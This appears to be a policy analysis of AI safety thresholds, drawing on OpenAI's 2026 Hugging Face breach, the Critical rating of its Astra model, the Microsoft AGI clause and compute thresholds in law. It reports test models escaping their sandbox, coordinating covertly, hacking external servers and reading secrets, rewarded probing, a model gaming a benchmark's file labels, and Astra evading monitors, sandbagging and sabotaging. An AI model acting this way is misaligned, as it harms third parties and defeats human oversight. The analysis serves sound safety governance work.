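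The guidelines also change who can stop a training run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that a colleague must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, and that any of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. This gives the reviewers much more power than the 2025 framework gave the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and working on a framework to formalize them. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse on release.

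OpenAI still supports some use of thresholds, since it also wants developers to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company did not specify where the first limit would be or what evidence a developer would need to pass it. The analysis also calls for any agreement to name who would review that evidence and who could order a pause.

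## What companies did when models reached a threshold

OpenAI first invoked its Critical threshold in August 2026, for a model called Astra that it had not yet released. Less than three weeks earlier, it had discovered that other models it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after both events. The breach had already led to some of these measures before OpenAI invoked the threshold, and most of the measures can be matched to one event or the other by date.

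### The Hugging Face breach

The breach involved two models that OpenAI was testing to measure how well they could attack software. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see the most they could do. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. The other, a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. Copies of the research model that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere. They reached the internet without permission, exchanged notes with each other and, on 11 July, began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also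 got into OpenAI's systems, where they read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI already had monitors that could have caught the breach. They check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. Before the breach, OpenAI used them on many of its main training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitoring in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used the breach to improve its monitors.

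*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said monitoring was not running because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any company that assigns safeguards according to a model's measured capability can make this mistake. It has to test the model to find out how dangerous it is, and until it has the results it may not think the test itself needs much protection. OpenAI's framework did little to prevent this, because for a model rated High in cybersecurity it required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour only before wide use inside the company, which does not include testing.

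Staff also had warnings well before the breach:

- In late May, an internal team saw a model using the improvised message board and other cases of models reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after the models' activity had caused an outage, the security team opened an investigation. It removed exposed passwords and keys, rebuilt the affected server and restarted the tests. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board.

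The earliest of these signs came about six weeks before the breach, and the June alert came two weeks before it. OpenAI now says some of them should have led to an earlier response.

This matches only part of what the delay hypothesis predicts. OpenAI had the warnings and the means to act, but there is no sign that anyone was waiting for a model to reach Critical before acting. The people who saw the first signs and the people who handled the outage did not have a shared understanding of what was happening. Clearer rules about whom to tell would probably have helped more than a lower threshold. OpenAI has since started writing such rules, including rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

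During the investigation, OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that unauthorised messages between copies, and attempts to probe the systems around them, had become more common as training went on. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which probably encouraged it. The pattern roughly matches the continuous view of progress in *Continuity Assumptions*, which predicted that early, clumsy misbehaviour would give developers time to study the problem and pause. OpenAI had that time but did not know it, because it looked at the trend only after the breach.

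### What the breach stopped and what the threshold stopped

OpenAI responded first by halting research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in the breach on 21 July and said it was accepting slower research while it fixed the flaws. By 28 July it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including Astra. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

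OpenAI tested Astra, which was not involved in the breach, in early August and concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability. The next day OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, and to recommend security controls to outside testers, who might otherwise have repeated OpenAI's mistake.

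| Date in 2026 | Safeguards that began | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breach | Monitoring of many main training runs and most internal use of coding agents | Earlier preparation |
| February onwards | Stronger protection against misuse of released models, improved at each launch | First High rating in cybersecurity |
| From 19 July | A halt to the tests, then to other research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The breach |
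| After the breach, for two weeks | A pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The breach |
| Between the breach and 18 August | Stronger isolation, and monitoring of all training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol | Mostly the breach |
| 7 August | Monitoring of all other use of Astra with tools, better protection against theft and a pause in Astra work that fell short | The finding that Astra might be Critical |
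| After 7 August | Alignment tests that a version of Astra must pass before staff can use it, and a period of restricted use | The same finding |
| 3 September | Monitoring of customers' use of Astra with tools, and limited access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities | The Critical rating |

Not all of OpenAI's explanations fit this division. It told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, describes strict controls on training and testing that followed the breach and addressed weaknesses it had exposed. A separate set of controls followed the finding about Astra. The system card is more specific and probably the better guide, though the same engineers had to make many of these changes within a few weeks, and each event must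 have made the other seem more urgent.

Mowshowitz suspects a third cause, the behavior of OpenAI's models. In an August 2026 post on his newsletter, thezvi, he counts three pauses besides the initial halt: the two-week one, the pause in Astra work that did not meet the new requirements, and an indefinite hold on OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning. He quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that training had slowed because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the models' behavior may have been OpenAI's main reason, with the breach and the advance in capability as further ones. If he is right, the capability threshold explains even less of the slowdown than the table suggests, because OpenAI's framework measures what models can do, and in most cases misbehaving more often would not push a model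 across a threshold.

In the same post, the security researcher Joshua Saxe offers a less flattering explanation. He argues that pausing is in a company's own interest when its models break out of their tests and sabotage its work, because it is losing money and risking lawsuits. Mowshowitz accepts that self-interest played a part but still gives OpenAI credit for acting. The motive matters for predicting what a company will do at the next threshold, because a bad test result alone doesn't harm a company in the way that continuing as before would obviously have harmed OpenAI after the breach. Only the measures from 7 August onwards can clearly be attributed to a bad test result.

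### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt

Forlini writes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. The written rule is a little weaker, since it requires a halt only until the company has specified the necessary safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new requirements, which was less than the rule required, at least on a strict reading.

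OpenAI may well have specified the safeguards by then, leaving the work that met them free to go ahead. If so, a company that promises to halt development can meet that promise in a day by deciding quickly what the safeguards should be. Because the framework had left the safeguards open, OpenAI also chose the standard when it had most to gain from an easy one. The standard was still demanding enough that a significant number of Astra projects were on hold eleven days later.

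On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI's models were by then approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI wanted the new rules to cover training as well as release and to reflect the conditions in which its models now worked. The breach supports extending the rules to training, because a rule about releases could not have prevented harm by a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

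The largest run, which was training future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements. Four days later, OpenAI publicly confirmed that Astra itself was Critical. The framework did not forbid restarting first, since the safeguards were in place, and OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experiments. But a reader who knew only that the company halts development at Critical would have expected the confirmation to come before the restart.

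### What the safeguards cost

Of the new safeguards with published prices, monitoring is the most expensive. Simple detectors called classifiers check the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it processes. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is one of the most serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work.

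OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Constantin describes this as a fifth of the machine, which makes it sound larger than it is, because the 20% applies only to the monitored models. If those models account for 30% of a company's computing, monitoring would add 6% to the total (20% of 30%). The 20% figure also varies a lot by type of work.

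OpenAI said that the pauses and engineering work had delayed its research at great cost, but gave no figure. Forlini reports that outside experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that the computing power for investigating the breach alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. The released model also sometimes slows or stops customers' legitimate work, including tasks that have little to do with cybersecurity.

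These figures help explain why OpenAI had not monitored everything from the start. A 20% overhead is substantial for a company short of computing power, especially when it expects the monitors to find nothing. But OpenAI could have monitored the tests that led to the breach with far fewer resources than it later used. Those tests were an obvious place to begin, because the models in them were told to attack software and had most of their safeguards off.

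### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence came from standard tests, trials by the company's own experts and an outside evaluator, and it did not all support the same conclusion.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. OpenAI gave this result little weight because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one task, it failed with the flaw it had been asked to use, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 flaws that became public after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

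The trials by OpenAI's experts matched the wording of the threshold more closely. The experts chose a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and well protected, and supervised Astra without giving it any ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to try again on the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It broke into the core of the operating system within 12 hours.

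Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But OpenAI says Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical, though a stricter reading of its definition could have kept the model below the threshold. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's experts described successes against two, and the outside evaluator's results suggest that the best-protected systems were still out of reach. The rating counts against the dispute hypothesis, under which a company should have contested the meaning of the threshold just when a duty was about to begin.

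It is a fairly weak one, though, because OpenAI made the decision late. By 1 September it had most of the safeguards in place and was two days from releasing the model. A Critical rating did not require it to wait any longer, and customers could also take the rating as a sign that Astra was unusually capable. The decision of 7 August is better evidence. OpenAI had only a few days of preliminary results then, and rating Astra only High would have saved it a good deal of work and delay. It had also discovered the breach less than three weeks before, which must have made an optimistic reading hard to defend.

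### A limited release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but because the model had reached the threshold, the company restricted its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to approved defenders later. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, other users could ask for help with defensive work, such as reviewing code for security, but not for working attacks.

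The company had also trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more often. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Another test, based on the breach, gave models very difficult tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that a model with no failures in such tests may still be unreliable elsewhere.

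OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected too. OpenAI found these problems mostly by instructing the model to misbehave, and it found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol when not given such instructions. Even so, Mowshowitz had warned that safeguards designed for one model may fail on the next. The monitoring that OpenAI had just spent so much on was already weaker against Astra, the first model to which it fully applied.

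Astra's release also gives a rough idea of lead time. OpenAI discovered the breach on 19 July, so it prepared the new safeguards in a little over six weeks, including 27 days after the finding about Astra. The earlier example assumed six months. If safeguards take a month and a half and the other assumptions stay the same, a company needs five and a half months from trigger to danger instead of ten, and the trigger can be as high as 39% of the dangerous level instead of 18%. But six weeks was enough partly because OpenAI already had monitors and filters to build on. If it has to replace chain-of-thought monitoring, the next set of safeguards could take much longer.

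OpenAI had more warning than this schedule implies. It had released its first model rated High in cybersecurity in February, about six months before it found that Astra might be Critical. That was a good time to decide what a Critical rating would require. The February rating led OpenAI to steadily improve its protections against misuse by customers, but not to monitor its own cybersecurity tests, where the serious harm occurred.

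In *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026), John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, made a similar criticism. He said that AI companies had spent more than a year telling everyone else about the need for safeguards without adopting them themselves. OpenAI did have safeguards on its public products, and it believes they would have prevented the breach, but Strand is right that it was slower to apply them to its own research. He concluded that companies need outside oversight. Nick Mo of Ridge Security Technology, another executive quoted in the article, objected that openly available models already had similar abilities, so restricting legitimate customers mainly hurts defenders. His objection applies to limits on access, not to monitoring a company's own tests.

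The safeguards were already in place when OpenAI released Astra and said that AGI might have arrived, so that statement did not influence their adoption.

### Two precautions over biology in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of its third AI Safety Level (ASL-3), although no accident had prompted it to do so. It adopted them as a precaution against the model's misuse for biological weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

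Anthropic had also done much of the preparation beforehand. Its policy had described safeguards for this level since 2023, so its staff knew roughly what they had to build and which models would require it. OpenAI's staff had no equivalent description for a Critical model. Anthropic did narrow its security standard in the same month that the standard took effect, but the filters and security controls were working when the model came out.

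It is hard to tell whether the safeguards were needed. Karnofsky admitted that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence nine months later, which could mean that it acted too soon, that the safeguards were stopping people, or that too few people had tried. A company that waited for proof of danger would have gone all nine months without safeguards.

OpenAI first rated a model High in biology that July, when it released ChatGPT agent. It too acted as a precaution, without definite proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In June it had outlined its preparations for models approaching the threshold. OpenAI later cited these preparations in its announcement about Astra as an example of the framework working as intended, saying it had strengthened safeguards, expanded testing, consulted outside experts and added security controls.

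OpenAI wrote this brief account a year later, when it wanted to show that its framework worked. But the order of events supports it, since OpenAI announced the preparations before giving the rating. In cybersecurity, by contrast, it extended its monitoring to the riskiest tests only after those tests had gone wrong.

Both biology cases fit the focus hypothesis. The companies had named a capability, expected their models to reach it soon, and had safeguards ready at about the right time without an accident prompting them. But these cases may not generalise, for two reasons. Filters for dangerous biology affect a small share of customers, so they disrupt a company much less than halting its largest training run. The danger also came from users, and developers had already spent years trying to prevent misuse. They were less used to monitoring a model during their own experiments, and neither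 OpenAI's High threshold nor its Critical one had led the company to make anyone responsible for that in time.

### A model judged to be below the line

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which covers models that could stand in for the few specialists able to develop new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would reveal a step change before it happened.

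No incident was involved, and the threshold did not require any new safeguards. The model remained subject to the existing protections against help with known weapons. This makes it hard to notice when a company wrongly decides that a model is below a threshold. Outsiders could ask whether OpenAI's pause in work on Astra had been necessary, but a wrong decision of this kind prompts no action and looks the same as a correct one until someone uses the model to do harm.

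OpenAI's biology tests on Astra show how hard it is to measure how close a model is to a threshold. In one test, models predict how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve, and a lower error score is better. OpenAI set its warning level at 9.40 after consulting 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing a number was difficult. Astra scored 13.13, and a version trained without the usual refusals scored 12.58. Both were well short of the warning level, but nobody knows what a score of 9.40 would mean in a laboratory.

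OpenAI also retired an older test, in which models had to pick the one protein in five that would bind to a target. OpenAI had set the warning level at 30%. Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored zero, which would suggest that Astra, the more advanced model, was further from danger. OpenAI examined the records and found that some earlier versions of the model had used a label in the test's files to work out the number of correct answers. Scores from such a test can be too high or too low.

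SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that two versions of Astra were the first models it had tested that could design workable proteins within the limits of its task. Astra set new records on some of SecureBio's other tests, scored about the same as Sol on others and did worse on one. Designing proteins is a laboratory skill and a long way from making a weapon, but the results fit the pattern that worries Mowshowitz, in which a new ability appears between one model and the next while some scores barely change.

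The cybersecurity results also support his doubt. On an internal test with 22 targets, Sol succeeded against one and Astra against ten. OpenAI had rated Sol High, and after only a few days of testing Astra, it found that it could not rule out Critical. If OpenAI had been relying on its earlier tests for advance warning, it would have had little time to prepare, but it managed because the breach had already forced it to start preparing.

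Anthropic may not get such a push in biology, and nobody should want one. If Anthropic can't rely on its tests for warning of a step change, it would be safer to build the safeguards for the higher threshold while its models still appear to be below it. It could do much of this work now, because its current plan for that level mostly extends existing protections to more uses.

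## AGI as a contract term and a company announcement

Each threshold in company frameworks concerns a particular danger. OpenAI has also attached consequences to AGI as a whole, in a 2018 public promise and in its contract with Microsoft, its biggest outside investor. In September 2026, OpenAI's president said he thought AGI had arrived. By then, nothing in the contract depended on AGI's arrival, and OpenAI had given little indication of how it viewed the promise.

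### The Microsoft clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to the news site The Decoder, the 2019 contract let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board decided the company had achieved AGI.

On paper, the clause also protected the public. OpenAI had reserved AGI for its nonprofit parent to govern. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by lawyers critical of the company's move away from nonprofit control, points out that this left OpenAI free not to sell AGI at all if that was better for humanity.

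Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, pieced together the later terms from public statements and press reports.

| Date | How the companies would recognise AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | No published test | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023, as reported in December 2024 | Systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion | The same |
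| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusivity, and its rights to confidential research methods, which would last through 2030 at most |
| February 2026 | "Unchanged" | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | No longer relevant | Nothing |

The profit definition was less precise than it looks. Accountants can measure profits, but the "ability" to generate them is a forecast, which two companies can easily disagree about. The definition would also have made a poor safety trigger, because a model can help someone build a weapon without generating $100 billion in profits.

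The larger problem was that each company gained from a different definition of AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that Microsoft's rights were worth $5 billion a year and that two reasonable definitions put AGI two years apart. Under the looser definition, Microsoft would lose its rights two years earlier, at a cost of $10 billion, much of which OpenAI could hope to gain, although the technology would be the same. This could cause trouble even if both companies were honest, because people with billions of dollars at stake tend to be more convinced by the reading that favors them.

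According to The Decoder, by June 2025 Microsoft was withholding its approval of OpenAI's restructuring because it wanted the clause removed. Landymore, in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, reports that Microsoft no longer believed OpenAI could achieve AGI and that OpenAI was considering an antitrust suit. If Microsoft really thought AGI was out of reach, the clause should not have mattered to it. Its hard bargaining suggests it was worried about a declaration of AGI, whether or not AGI itself arrived.

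This partly supports the dispute hypothesis, since an important decision stalled over a clause about AGI. But the companies were arguing about whether to keep the clause, and there is no sign that they disagreed about whether a particular model qualified as AGI. The stalled decision was also a corporate restructuring, not a safety measure.

The October 2025 deal gave the final decision on whether AGI had been reached to an expert panel instead of OpenAI, though the panel would still have had to apply the contract's definition. The 2030 limit on Microsoft's research rights was probably the more useful change. A declaration at the end of 2025 would have ended those rights five years early, but one at the end of 2029 would have ended them only a year early, so the companies would have had less to fight over as time passed. The deal also stopped excluding AGI from Microsoft's rights, so the clause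 no longer served its protective purpose, though it kept its financial purpose for another six months.

On 27 April 2026, two months after the companies said the definition was unchanged, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI would make capped payments to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* attributes the talks to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would break the existing contract, so approaching AGI does not seem to have been the immediate cause.

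Dates removed the reason to argue over what counts as AGI, because the definition no longer affected how long anyone's rights lasted. They suit payments, where both sides mainly need to know how long the payments will continue. They would suit safeguards much less well, because danger depends on what models can do. In the earlier example, planners expected models to handle 32-hour tasks in month 20. If capability doubled every two months instead of every four, models would handle 32-hour tasks in month 10 and 1,024-hour tasks by month 20, so a safeguard due in month 20 would arrive ten months late.

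The October terms for research rights suggest a better design, in which a safeguard starts when AI reaches an agreed capability or on an agreed date, whichever comes first. The capability trigger covers unexpectedly fast progress, and the date limits how long a dispute over the capability can delay the safeguard.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Shortly before OpenAI released Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and called it an "irrelevant marketing term" (Hermes, 2026, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*). On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing about the model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

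Brockman's claims in the rest of the briefing were softer than the slogan. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then added, "I think we’re there." He gave the same personal view in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026).

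Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel, and Microsoft would have had strong reason to contest it. By September, Brockman could use the term as he liked. Anyone who wants AGI to serve as a signal therefore faces a trade-off, because people fight over the term when money or duties depend on it and learn very little from a company's use of it when nothing does.

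OpenAI's leaders did not agree on a date for AGI. Not For Private Gain (2026) cites a recent interview in which Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. News reports of the briefing also attributed different definitions of AGI to OpenAI. Constantin gave the company's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, while Franzen used its older one, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

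Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither he nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and noted that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. It therefore compared Astra's results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed.

One of these was ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out its goals without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved Astra's reasoning between requests. The organisation that runs the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra's other results were uneven, with 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench. This fits Toner's picture of systems that meet some definitions of AGI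 and fall well short of others.

*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Australian specialists also disputed the claim. Siegler thought that nothing would change overnight and that a different detail from the briefing could matter far more: Astra was the first model OpenAI had released with earlier models playing a significant role in supervising its training. That is a step towards recursive self-improvement, the kind of specific development Toner would rather people watched.

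Within days of the briefing, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that OpenAI used Astra only afterwards, to formalise and check it. Anyone who waited for a public announcement of AGI before starting safety work would therefore have started when OpenAI already had a model stronger than Astra.

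### What the announcement required

No safety duty followed from Brockman's statement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for particular dangers but not for AGI. Governments had not tied duties to the term either. Constantin notes that the American government's review of Astra was voluntary and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

The nonprofit's right to govern AGI might have mattered here, but it had not survived the restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of any model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. This power is more useful than the old one in at least one respect, because the committee can act without anyone first deciding whether a system is AGI.

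The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for models to be delayed twice, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. Not For Private Gain nonetheless expresses doubt that the committee can oversee the company well, since its members are part-time and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. The committee can use its authority at any time, but it needs enough time to notice when it should.

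OpenAI did start talking differently about competition. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported on its calls for a slower race. Three days later, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Altman wanted the industry to put competition aside to deal with safety risks, and that a coordinated plan might come soon. The AGI announcement may have contributed to this change. But the Hugging Face breach and the Critical rating had given OpenAI more concrete reasons to worry, and Altman's hint did not oblige the company to do anything.

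### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter attached a safety duty to AGI. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

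The promise has some of the features of a good if-then commitment, and OpenAI made it five years before Anthropic published its first policy. It names an action, and its trigger comes before AGI, because a better-than-even chance within two years means the forecaster's median date is less than two years away. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 would invoke the promise in 2028, while someone who expects it in 2047 would wait until 2045. OpenAI did not specify whose forecast counts, which projects are safety-conscious, or who decides whether a project is.

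daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* argues that the promise already applies, because Altman's forecasts put AGI about two years away and OpenAI's models trailed Anthropic's and Google's in public rankings. But the rankings compare models that are already available and do not measure either rival's chance of building AGI. They also put two rivals ahead of OpenAI, while the Charter seems to be written for a single leading project that everyone else could join.

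Brockman's claim also raises the question of whether the promise still applies, which depends on how AGI is defined. The promise applies only if another project gets close to AGI "before we do". If Astra is AGI, OpenAI may already have got there first, in which case the promise can never take effect. If Altman is right that AGI was still some months off, any safety-conscious rival ahead of OpenAI could have met the condition that same week.

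The legal status of OpenAI's Charter is weak. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on keeping the Charter when OpenAI restructured, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called it "one of the key concessions that we got". The California agreement requires the new company to publish the Charter as a description of its principles. According to Not For Private Gain, the Charter's promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

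Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had issued new principles that gave AGI less emphasis and left out the promise to step aside. The Charter, which contains the promise, was still on the company's website in September. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm whether it remained committed to the promise and describe how it had prepared. There is no public sign that the company has ever invoked the promise.

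OpenAI may have a respectable reason for dropping its 2018 promise to stop competing and help the leading project. Altman has written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is "for no one to have the ring". If every company stopped competing and helped the leader, one project would hold that power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, similarly argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and proposes shared safety standards for all developers. In 2018 the company was more worried about a race. It is entitled to change its mind, but while the old promise stays on its website, competitors and regulators can't tell whether to rely on it.

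### Two thresholds in one week

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Two days later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Both statements were about the same model and came from the same company under the same commercial pressure, so the comparison is unusually close.

| | Critical in cybersecurity | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Written in April 2025 and applied to the model | None specified, although the Charter contains one |
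| Evidence | Attacks on real software, supervised by experts, and an outside evaluation | Brockman's own judgement |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee, after advice from a safety group | Each reader |
| Duty attached | Safeguards during development, and a halt until the company has specified them | None |
| What OpenAI did as a result | Monitored the model, limited access and paused some work | Nothing identifiable |

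The cybersecurity threshold was also flawed because OpenAI had not specified the safeguards in advance and its commitment to halt was voluntary. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, but the framework doesn't contain that commitment. Still, the threshold led to action within a day of the first finding, while the AGI announcement led to no action that anyone can trace.

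The comparison cannot establish that the written definition explains the difference, because the threshold also had tests, a decision procedure and attached duties, any of which might have been enough. The threshold concerned a danger that OpenAI's models had just demonstrated on another company's servers, while AGI is not a danger in itself. The incentives differed too, because a Critical rating restricted what OpenAI could sell, whereas talk of AGI was good publicity for a new product.

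The older uses of AGI provide limited evidence. The Charter attached a duty to a vague condition, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have acted on it. The Microsoft contract reportedly had a written definition, but it governed money rather than safeguards, and the companies negotiated the clause away before anyone applied it. So neither a duty without a workable test nor a definition without a safety duty led to action. Both cases also differ from the cybersecurity rating in other ways. A stronger test would compare several companies with similar models, some with written definitions but no duties and some with both.

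## Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have avoided attaching duties to AGI, except in some bills aimed at superintelligence. The main European and American laws on advanced models instead use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as their initial criterion. They measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers).

Training compute is appealing as a trigger because developers have to reserve chips well in advance and so know roughly how much they will use before training starts, whereas they can test for dangerous capabilities only once a model exists. A number is also harder to dispute than a description of what a model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Commission could not feasibly list the abilities that make a model general-purpose. It wanted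 a criterion that developers could check easily and chose compute, which it called "an imperfect proxy".

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses using a compute threshold as an initial filter. Such a filter only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, not mark the point where danger begins. It works badly if it misses dangerous models or catches too many harmless ones.

### Estimating training compute

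A language model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and it learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. With P parameters and D tokens, the total is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

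6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but only about a third of the 10^26 that California and New York use. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same data needs 9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold.

Developers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed they expect to achieve. One of the Commission's examples uses a chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that it runs at half speed. A developer with 16,000 of these chips would pass 10^25 operations in about 15 days and 10^26 in about 146 days. A developer planning the longer run would know almost five months ahead that the model was going to cross the American threshold.

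### What each line requires

| Measure | Line | What it requires | When the duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, and security | Notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross; other duties from the main pretraining run |
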